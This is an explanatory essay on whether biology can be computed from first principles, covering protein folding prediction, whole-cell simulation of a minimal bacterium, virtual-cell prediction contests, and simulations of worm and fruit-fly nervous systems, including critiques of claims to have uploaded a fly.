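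RNA shows even more clearly how much these networks rely on data. Like proteins, many RNA molecules fold into definite shapes, but the archive contains far fewer RNA structures. In 2024, almost every RNA prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known, and neural networks did no better than older methods.

CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a plateau and designed the 2026 round around the remaining weaknesses, including antibodies, RNA, large complexes and proteins that change shape. The results of the 2026 round came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and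 selects the best candidate. First places don't show how close the predictions came to experimentally determined structures, so we can't tell from them whether the plateau has ended.

### Myers's two claims about proteins

Myers made two claims about proteins in 2010, and they have fared very differently.

Myers's first point was that biologists had not solved the problem of getting from sequence to folded shape, and that solving it was "an essential first step". The problem was unsolved then, but it has since been solved for most single proteins, at least in the sense of predicting the final shape. Solving it was never essential to building a machine with human abilities, because engineers can train a neural network without knowing the shape of any protein. It was not strictly essential even to growing a brain in software, since measurements might replace calculation, as Myers allowed.

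Myers's second claim was that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer the sequence of an unknown protein and get back "a complete description of all of its functions". He was right, even though AlphaFold 2 arrived that year, and the claim still holds today.

A protein's shape limits what it can do but doesn't determine how strongly it acts or in which circumstances. In a direct test of this at the 2024 round of CASP, drug companies supplied proteins and small molecules that bind to them. The groups had to predict how tightly each molecule binds, which is one simple aspect of function. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of just 0.42 with the measured ones, meaning they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. The organisers then gave the groups the measured structures and let them try again, but their predictions did not improve.

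Many proteins also have more than one shape. Some switch between two forms as they work, and AlphaFold often finds only one of them. CASP's assessors counted ten targets of this kind in 2024 and judged the predictions for five to be partial successes. Entrants predicted a previously unknown form with high accuracy in only one case, and the archive contained distant relatives of that protein in the same form.

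Other stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they never settle into one shape. A correct prediction for these lists the possible shapes with a probability for each. CASP tested this with a flexible link of only six residues between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

Progress has been better on ranking mutations. Networks trained on protein sequences learn which amino acids are usual at each position, and an unusual one is more likely to do harm. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, mentions a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, matched ESM-2, a specialised network, at ranking mutations in the protein SOD1. A ranking can help a doctor judge whether a mutation is dangerous, but it doesn't show what the altered protein does in the cell.

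Several groups are now trying to predict function directly. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* combines a network that represents proteins with a language model that reasons about them in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models designed new proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. Design is easier than what Myers demanded, which was to predict everything that an arbitrary protein does. A designer needs only one protein that does one job, and can discard the failures.

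Few human proteins have a complete description of their functions even after decades of experiments. Myers's prediction was therefore very safe, and its success is weak evidence about what AI can do.

### Predicting an outcome without simulating the process

Anyone can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without calculating how it rolls. AlphaFold similarly predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, though the problem is much more complicated and AlphaFold relies on what it has learned from thousands of known structures. Hiesinger claims that there is no shortcut through development, which, like folding, is a process in which many small interactions lead to a structured result. Folding shows that a computer can predict in minutes the outcome of a process that seems to require step-by-step simulation, but it does not show that the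 steps along the way can also be predicted without simulating them.

The path a protein takes to its final shape sometimes matters. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a 2023 review, describes a simulation of a chain of 27 beads on a grid. The chain quickly collapsed into a loose ball, searched slowly and at random for a critical intermediate arrangement, and then folded rapidly. Explaining why a protein folds slowly requires this kind of information, which the finished shape does not provide.

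Levinthal described an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that is assembled from two similar or identical halves and then survives up to 90°C. His group found mutant bacteria that produced working enzyme only below 37°C, although the mutant enzyme, once formed, was also stable up to 90°C. The mutation interfered with assembly and not with the finished enzyme. Someone could therefore predict the final structure perfectly and still not know that the mutant bacteria fail to make it at body temperature.

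AlphaFold also depended on the many structures of natural proteins that biologists had measured over decades, and on the related sequences produced by evolution. The poor results for RNA suggest that predictions are worse when much of this data is missing.

General-purpose AI models provide further evidence. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked 12 coding agents to predict structures from the 2024 round without specialised neural networks. The best agent with access to databases of sequences and structures averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9, and the best without access averaged 24.1. Where the archive held no similar structure, even the agents with database access scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that such models mostly remember biological data. Tu's tests partly support this. Anthropic's latest Claude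 models could predict the next amino acid in little-studied bacterial proteins but failed when Tu shuffled the sequences, which suggests that Anthropic had trained them on many protein sequences. But they also succeeded on proteins that became public only after their training, so they had learned general patterns as well as particular examples.

The order of events matters most for the argument about artificial minds. Myers put folding first, then the simulation of development, and only then a simulated brain. But it was an AI system that solved the prediction problem, before anyone had simulated a human brain. An unsolved problem in biology is evidence that AI is far off only if engineers have to solve it before they can build AI. Folding was not such a problem, and anyone who cited its difficulty in 2010 as a sign of AI's limits had chosen a problem that AI would largely solve within ten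 years.

Protein folding was unusually well suited to machine learning because it had a precise question, a reliable score and a large public archive of answers. AlphaFold's success therefore does not show that the rest of biology will be as easy to predict, or that AlphaFold was a step towards a general mind. No comparable archive pairs thousands of genomes with complete maps of the brains they produced. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an open atlas from a newer system, ESMFold2, that greatly enlarges the collection of predicted structures. However many structures are available, a modeller who wants to predict what a cell will do also needs to know how many copies of each protein it contains, where they are, what they bind to and how fast they react.

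## Simulating a whole cell

A whole-cell model combines this kind of information about thousands of molecules in one simulation. The modellers enter each protein's function from experimental findings rather than deriving it from the protein's sequence. In 2012, two years after Myers's post, Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first model to include every gene of known function in an organism. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes, and wrote 28 programs for processes such as copying DNA, making proteins and using nutrients. For each simulated second, every program calculated its part of the cell's activity and updated a shared record of the cell's contents. Simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. In about 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium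 could survive the loss of a particular gene.

The modellers kept the work manageable by mostly ignoring where molecules were inside the cell and by calculating metabolism on the assumption that the bacterium grows as fast as its nutrients allow. Other modellers turned to a simpler organism to avoid these simplifications.

### A bacterium with 493 genes

Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, by cutting a bacterial genome down to little more than the genes the cell needs to grow and divide. It has 493 genes on a single circular chromosome of about 543,000 base pairs. Of these, 452 code for proteins, and *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* lists 91 as having unclear functions. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that a later model of Syn3A still contained 30 essential genes of unknown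 function.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle in three dimensions, from birth to division. No single method could handle everything in the cell, so they linked several:

- Proteins and RNA molecules are individual particles on a grid with a spacing of 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They move at random between neighbouring positions and can react when they meet.
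- The copying of genes into RNA happens as a series of random events, each with a set probability per second.
- Small molecules such as sugars are too numerous to follow one by one. Equations calculate how fast their amounts change, given the amounts present.
- The chromosome is a flexible chain of 54,338 beads, one for every ten base pairs, which random thermal motion jostles about.
- The membrane grows as the simulated cell makes fats and membrane proteins and inserts them.

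These parts exchange results throughout the run. For example, the metabolic equations determine how many DNA building blocks are available, and the cell copies its chromosome more slowly when the building blocks run short. The chromosome's movement also changes where each gene lies on the grid.

The timing of division shows how the cell's parts depend on one another. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) describes a typical run. The cell starts to copy its DNA after 5 minutes and finishes by 50. Its volume has doubled by 65 minutes, when it is a sphere with a radius of 252 nanometres. It then has enough contents for two daughters with a radius of 200 nanometres each, but not enough membrane, because two such spheres have 26% more surface than the large one. The cell needs another 40 minutes to make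 the rest, so it divides at 105 minutes.

Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the length of the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The modellers ran the simulation 50 times with slightly different starting conditions. Each run took four to six days on two graphics processors, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), and the 50 runs together used about 15,000 processor-hours. A six-day run took about 80 times as long as the bacterium's own cell cycle.

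### What the model was given and what it predicted

An error of two minutes in 105 is impressive, but the modellers repeatedly compared the simulation with experiments and refined it, and they used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. The result was therefore not a blind forecast like those in CASP.

Some of the timings follow almost directly from numbers they supplied. Two molecular machines copy the chromosome, starting at the same point and moving around the circle in opposite directions. The modellers set their speed at 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in *Mycoplasma*. Copying 543,379 base pairs should therefore take

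543,379 ÷ (2 × 100) ≈ 2,717 seconds, or about 45 minutes,

which is how long it takes in the simulation. The time to division is a better test, because it depends on metabolism, protein production and membrane growth all working together. An earlier model without spatial detail gave 97 minutes, according to Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*. The new model also reproduced the number of ribosomes and how long messenger RNAs last.

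The model's predictions about differences between daughter cells went further beyond the data. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that molecules were split between the two daughters almost as if by independent coin tosses. The randomness hardly matters for a protein with thousands of copies. But if a cell has only four copies of a molecule, about one division in eight will leave a daughter with none.

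Thornburg and colleagues modeled each protein as a particle with measured or estimated reaction rates, without simulating atoms or calculating how any protein folds. Some of the rates came from other bacteria because nobody had measured them in Syn3A. Their simplified model is further evidence against Myers's claim that a simulation needs every protein in complete detail, at least for a bacterium. Even so, finding the rates and assembling the model took a series of studies starting in 2018.

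The model also has known gaps. In real cells, several ribosomes often work along the same messenger RNA, but the model leaves this out, so it makes too little of some large proteins. More seriously, nobody knew how Syn3A separates its two chromosomes, so the modellers pushed them apart with an artificial force.

Maytin and colleagues then looked for a natural mechanism to replace the artificial force. Bacteria have ring-shaped protein complexes, called SMC complexes, that pull DNA into loops. In simulations of the chromosome alone, with simple growth curves in place of metabolism, the two copies usually separated without the artificial force if the complexes could pull the equivalent of at least one whole chromosome into loops. But the simulated DNA also became too compact. To correct this, they repeatedly made the beads three times as wide and then shrank them again. They admit that this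 step may compensate for a physical effect missing from the model, possibly the electrical repulsion between strands of DNA.

### How far it is to a human cell and an embryo

Applying the same method to a human cell would mean simulating roughly 60,000 times the volume. A newborn Syn3A cell has a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres, while a human cell grown in a laboratory typically has a volume of 2,000. The ratio of protein counts is similar. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a structural model of Syn3A with 7,193 proteins, built at half the cell's normal diameter and so an eighth of its volume. At the same density, a full-sized Syn3A cell would have about 58,000 proteins, while a human cell has several billion.

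A human cell also takes about a day to divide, 14 times as long as Syn3A. If the computing required grows in proportion to volume and time, simulating one human cell cycle would take about 800,000 times as much computing as one run of the bacterial simulation. At 300 processor-hours per run, that is 28,000 processor-years. A data centre with 100,000 processors could finish in a little over three months if the work divided perfectly among them, so computing power alone does not rule out simulating a single human cell.

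Lack of knowledge is the greater obstacle. Syn3A's 452 proteins make about 100,000 possible pairs, and the products of 20,000 human genes make about 200 million. Most pairs do not interact, but modellers have to find the ones that do and measure how strongly they interact. Human cells also have a nucleus, internal compartments and elaborate gene regulation, which Syn3A lacks or has only in a very simple form.

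The computing needed to simulate an embryo is also prohibitive. A newborn baby has roughly a trillion cells, and simulating all of them for just the last day before birth would occupy the same data centre for about 280 billion years, some twenty times the age of the universe. For simulating that day to cost what simulating a single human cell costs now, computing would have to become a trillion times cheaper, which requires forty doublings in computing per dollar. At the rate Kurzweil reports, one doubling every sixteen months, this would take 53 years.

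These figures apply only to a method that follows every protein in every cell. Much coarser models may be enough for development, as the worm's anchor cell and the map from eye to brain suggest. A modeller could use a detailed simulation to find out how one cell responds to its neighbours, then replace that cell with a short rule. But the Syn3A model cannot supply such rules for an embryo, because it omits the cell's responses to its surroundings and to other cells, and these responses drive development.

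### Learning the response from data

A machine-learning model might find the rules without simulating the molecules. The term "virtual cell" now often refers to a model trained to predict how a cell responds to a change, such as switching off a gene. Researchers hope to repeat AlphaFold's success by predicting the outcome of a process from many measured examples.

The data come mainly from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Biologists use a tool called CRISPRi to turn down, or "knock down", one chosen gene in each cell. They then count the messenger RNAs in individual cells to see which other genes have become more or less active. A virtual cell has to predict these changes for experiments that were not in its training data.

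The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has run an annual contest on this task since 2025. For the first round, it measured the effects of 300 gene knockdowns in one line of human embryonic stem cells, using about 300,000 cells. It gave contestants the data from 150 knockdowns for training and kept 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test (Kasianov, 2025, *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes*).

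Arc used three metrics. The first measured whether a model correctly identified which genes became more or less active. The second, the discrimination score, measured whether a predicted response was closer to the true response than to the responses to other knockdowns. The third was the average error over all genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models had a higher average error than a baseline that predicted the average state of the cells.

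A forecast of no change is a hard baseline to beat because most knockdowns affect few genes. Suppose an experiment measures 18,000 genes, and a knockdown changes 30 of them by one unit each. A forecast of no change has a total error of 30. A model that gets all 30 changes right but is wrong by 0.01 on every other gene has a total error of about 180. Its error is six times larger, although a biologist would find it far more useful.

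### Are the metrics or the models at fault?

The contest's rules made this problem worse. Arc did not penalise a model for scoring worse than the baseline on a metric, so teams had little reason to reduce their average error. A contestant, lcmchris, therefore called average error "almost useless" as a metric.

The discrimination score had a different weakness: a team could raise it by exaggerating its predictions. Suppose a knockdown changes two genes by +2 and −2, and a model predicts +0.1 and −0.1, which is the right direction but much too small. Another knockdown changes the same genes by 0 and +0.1. Adding up the differences for both genes, the prediction is 3.8 away from the real response and only 0.3 away from the other knockdown's, so it fails. Multiplying the prediction by 100 puts it 16 away from the real response and 20.1 away from the other, so it passes, even though the predicted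 changes of +10 and −10 are now five times too large.

Contestants found such tricks before the deadline. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that random data, after some transformations, scored better than the top models. In response, Arc added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. A team from the biotechnology company Altos Labs won it.

A similar dispute concerns a test outside the contest, in which models had to predict what happens when biologists increase the activity of two genes at once. The baseline adds the two separate effects. If one gene raises the activity of a third by two units and the other raises it by one, the baseline predicts a rise of three. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) reports that all seven neural networks tested had larger errors than this baseline. It also reports that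 critics of the test blame badly calibrated metrics for this result.

The critics are right that a poor metric can hide a good model. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier also complains that the field lacks robust and biologically meaningful metrics. Turbine, a company whose regression model briefly led the contest, objects more broadly in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that RNA is only an indirect sign of a cell's condition. It argues that developers should therefore test virtual cells on the practical questions people want them to answer.

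But bad metrics do not explain why simple methods did so well. The winning team of 2025, from BioMap Research, found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines even at predicting which genes were affected, where the example of many tiny errors does not apply in the same way. The team gave its neural network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to other knockdowns. If neural networks had learned how cells regulate their genes, these statistics should have helped them less.

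### The results of November 2026

The second contest was harder and had better scoring. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), it used six human cell lines from different tissues, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. Teams saw only the normal state of each line and a list of genes to knock down. Arc provided no training set, but teams could use any data they had or could find. Arc ranked the teams on six metrics.

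The results came out in November. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the leading scores:

| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of knockdowns in more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | More than 37 million cells, partly from its own experiments |

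The winning score combines six different measurements, so it is mainly useful for comparing teams and does not mean that Illumina got 44% of the responses right. Illumina's lead of 0.105 is large compared with the 0.02 that separated second place from seventh. Smaller gaps mean little. Arc found that a team could change its score by 0.004 just by altering how it turned a predicted average into individual cells, and third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart.

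The leading teams all started from experiments. Of the 300 genes in the final test, biologists had already knocked down 298 in two other cell lines. The teams took those results and adjusted them to the normal state of the new cells. X-team had a large pretrained network, but it combined the network's output with such measurements and corrected the result statistically. Illumina's advantage therefore probably came largely from its data, though FlowState, a team of two, reached second place by carefully cleaning up public datasets.

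Arc's analysis of the models' errors is more informative than their scores. When biologists knocked down the same gene in different cell lines, the responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models on the leaderboard predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of how cell types differ. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models do not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

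The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown in the leaderboard data typically had a clear effect on 22 to 44 genes, whereas Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if these included all 44, more than nine in ten of the predicted changes would not match a clear effect in the data, although some could be real effects too small for the experiment to detect. The models performed worst on a line of brain tumour cells in which knockdowns affect unusually many genes.

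These two faults are visible without a combined score, so the models really were weak in 2026, even though the metrics of 2025 had been poor. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026), a review published before the results, also calls generalisation and the prediction of such responses continuing challenges.

### What poor cell models hold back

Computing a brain from its genome requires predicting how responses differ between cell types, which these models can't do. The cells of an embryo become different because they respond differently to the same signals. A model that predicts nearly the same response in every cell type would not produce those differences, and its errors would accumulate as cells divided and passed on their states. An embryo's cells also pass through many states in which nobody has measured their responses. Developmental simulation is therefore a long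 way off unless biologists find much simpler rules or much better ways to learn them.

Poor cell models could also delay some of the benefits people expect from a singularity. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil anticipates very rapid medical progress, with simulated trials replacing much of the testing on people. A simulated trial would have to predict what a drug does in many kinds of cell and in a whole body. Entrants in the 2026 contest had to predict only what happens to RNA in one kind of cell after a change to one gene.

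Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, examined this limit in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that beyond some point, more intelligence helps research little if something else it needs is scarce. In biology, cells and animals grow at their own pace, many experiments cannot begin until others have finished, good data are scarce, and drugs must go through clinical trials. He therefore rejected the idea that a superhuman AI would transform medicine almost at once.

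Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. He imagined an AI that would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing laboratory work and inventing new methods of measurement. He thought a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a far larger number of capable researchers could make them much faster. He also argued that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so better drugs would need less testing.

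The argument depends on whether AI can reduce the number of experiments as well as the time people spend thinking. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent on experiments and trials. An AI that did all the other work instantly would cut the total only to seven years. Better predictions could help much more. Arc says that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials. If a good model of cells and tissues raised the success rate to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

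Biologists and AI companies are spending heavily on the assumption that a lack of experimental data is what limits their models. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion in October for data, computing and new measurement technology to train such models. The total includes $300 million from Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta, which would have less reason to pay for laboratory measurements if better algorithms were enough. Eyal Ben David, who leads Illumina's atlas project, credited its victory partly to the depth, variety and quality of its data. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work on Syn3A, does not intend her simulations to replace experiments.

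This supports Amodei's view that data and experiments limit progress, but it doesn't test his estimate of a tenfold speed-up. The contests measure how well a model predicts the results of experiments that Arc has already chosen and run. Amodei's forecast relies more on an AI's ability to choose the next experiment. A model with mediocre predictions could still help with that if it identified where its predictions were least certain.

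## Simulating the nervous systems of a worm and a fly

Brain emulation does not require simulating an embryo, but a modeller has to know how each neuron responds to the signals it receives and how much of the cell's chemistry affects that response. The worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are the best animals for finding this out, because biologists have mapped their nervous systems more completely than any others.

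Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well. If a user asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

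### The worm

Nobody has built a faithful simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, although biologists know its development better than that of any other animal. By 1983 John Sulston and others had traced every cell in the worm's body back to the egg, division by division. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and others published the wiring of its 302 neurons, after some 15 years of tracing them by hand through electron microscope images. The genome sequence, about 100 million base pairs long, followed in 1998.

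The wiring diagram lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. It does not give the strength of each synapse or its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A neuron might receive ten synapses from one partner and six from another. If all of them excite it equally, a signal from both partners adds up to +16. If the six are inhibitory, the total is +4, and if each of the six is also three times as strong as each of the ten, it is −8. The diagram would be the same in all three cases. Knowing which chemical a neuron releases narrows the options, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

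Most worm neurons also do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller needs to know how much signal each one passes on at every voltage. Biologists can measure this precisely with fine electrodes, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and they have to dissect and immobilise the worm first.

Neurons also send many signals outside the mapped connections. They release neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can drift to cells with which they have no synapse. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and others activated individual neurons with light and recorded how the rest of the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because of this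 signalling outside the synapses. Many of the fast effects depended on the release of the packets that carry neuropeptides. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

The worm's response to the same stimulus also changes over time. It alternates between roaming and staying in one area, sleeps while it moults, searches differently after losing its food, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. A wiring diagram records the connections between neurons at one moment and does not contain the rules for these changes.

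OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to combine what biologists knew about the worm. Its software connects a simulated body to neurons that can be modelled either very simply or with individual ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's channels, so the modellers estimated the others from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells.

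BAAIWorm, which Zhao and others published in 2024, closes that loop. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, each divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The simulated body has 96 muscles and reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards a source of food. Zhao and others checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and derived the settings of the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is therefore partly a result of the fitting, and many other settings might fit equally well.

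Simeon and others instead ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated from how quickly the errors shrank with more data that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm's wiring has been available for four decades, but the lack of a working emulation does not prove that the approach fails. The missing measurements were impossible for most of that time, and nobody has yet made them systematically. In 2023 researchers proposed to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to every other, and expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. Still, the worm does show that knowing how each cell arose and what it connects to is not enough to work out what the cell does.

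### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet the best model of its brain makes more successful predictions. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through the microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron, correcting its mistakes.

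Philip Shiu and others turned an early version of this map into a model of more than 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It represents each neuron as a single voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. A spike from another neuron raises or lowers the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and each synapse adds 0.3. A spike arriving through 20 synapses adds 6 millivolts, which is too little to make the neuron spike. A second such spike soon afterwards will push it over the threshold, but if it comes too late, the first 6 millivolts will have already leaked away.

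Software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and Shiu and others used these predictions to decide whether each neuron's synapses excite or inhibit. They gave every synapse the same strength, which was the only number they fitted. They set it so that strongly stimulating the neurons that taste sugar made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

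The model then predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and the effects of silencing or activating them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. One new finding was that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding. These tests are much more demanding than checking whether a simulated animal looks alive, because each one concerns the role of particular neurons.

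The fly model's results also cover a narrow range. Both circuits run fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement, and the model describes only the immediate response. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions, hormones and learning, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simply exciting other cells. The fly model probably does better than the worm models partly because its task is easier.

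A second model, by Lappalainen and others, covers about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the connectome, then trained the unknown strengths of those connections until the network could detect motion in film clips. Individual neurons in the model developed responses that biologists had already measured in real flies, such as responding to movement in one direction, although the researchers had not trained them to do so.

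### Eon Systems's virtual fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate brains, combined both models with a simulated body. A co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A couple of days later chief executive Michael Andregg announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts reached millions of people, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

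Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. It runs in a loop that repeats for every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
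3. Software reads the activity of a few selected output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

More than a thousand neurons carry signals from a fly's brain down to its body. Eon's engineers selected a handful that earlier experiments had linked to particular actions. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 controls feeding. The engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the movement.

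In a real fly, the legs are controlled by the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has at least 15,000 neurons. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. It moves its legs with controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate how flies walk, so the brain model only supplies commands to go forward or turn. The elaborate visual activity in the demonstration also had little effect on the fly's behaviour, and the company calls it "somewhat decorative".

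Eon Systems acknowledged these limits in its technical account. It compared the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. It said that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and that the result did not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. It called the fly "a research platform and a demonstration platform", which is a fair description of something very different from an upload.

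The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected that a body that can already walk by itself can hide the failures of the brain controlling it. It argued that such a body could make even a random generator's output look like fly behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A short program with the rules "if dusty, groom; if touching sugar, eat; otherwise approach the food" might have produced much the same video. The foundation wants researchers to test an emulation by comparing its internal activity with that of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

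Andregg defends his wording by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. But if any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, and the new body added little to the claim. The word "upload" also suggests that a particular fly now exists in a computer. The wiring came from one fly, but the model contains nothing that fly had learned except whatever its synapse counts preserve.

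Eon could test how much the connectome contributed by scrambling the connections, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the fly still finds its food. Its account includes no such comparison.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In response to such claims, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately absurd experiment, published in eLife in August as *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly, randomly wiring 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They also trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

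The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that realistic behaviour does not show that a model is biologically accurate, and called their own model "scientifically meaningless". They had not changed the worm's connections, so all the learning took place in the added network. They thought a randomly connected network could have worked just as well in place of the worm's brain.

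Three reviewers, whose reports eLife published with the paper, accepted the warning but doubted some of the reasoning. One pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested the claim about random networks, and asked them to try a random or shuffled one. Another suggested that the worm's neurons might have contributed something real, because worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, and the added network may have converted one rhythm into the other. The same reviewer expected the trick to be harder to repeat with less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight, and asked how anyone would recognise a meaningless model if its absurdity were less obvious.

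The experiment also used a trained network to connect brain and body, whereas Eon chose the connections by hand, so it can't show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing. But it refutes the idea that a brain model must be right because its body walks well, since one counterexample is enough. The experiment doesn't affect the best evidence for Shiu's model, which comes from silencing and activating neurons in real flies.

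### Do the molecules matter?

The biologist Dennis Bray argues in *Wetware* (2009) that single cells compute. The bacterium *E. coli* has no neurons, yet it swims towards food by comparing the current concentration of nutrients with the concentration a few seconds earlier. Its memory consists of small chemical groups that enzymes add to and remove from its receptors. A neuron contains far more protein than a bacterium, so a model that reduces it to one voltage may leave out much of what it does.

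The physicist Richard Jones makes a related argument in his 2014 essay *Your mind will not be uploaded*. Engineers can emulate an old computer on a new one because its designers separated the logic from the physics. Each transistor counts as either on or off, so its exact voltage doesn't matter. The brain had no designer, and Jones sees no reason why evolution would have separated its logic from its physics. He thinks biology processes information with molecules, which behave partly at random, so an emulation would have to simulate the molecules.

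Both arguments show only that a coarse model might fail. Biophysicists can reproduce the bacterium's memory with a few equations for the average number of chemical groups, without following any individual protein. Although nobody designed the fly's brain to have separate levels, Shiu's model predicted the roles of many neurons with one voltage per cell and one strength for all synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections differed between two worms of the same age and sex. Both animals still behave like worms, so a model of a typical worm presumably doesn't need to get every connection right.

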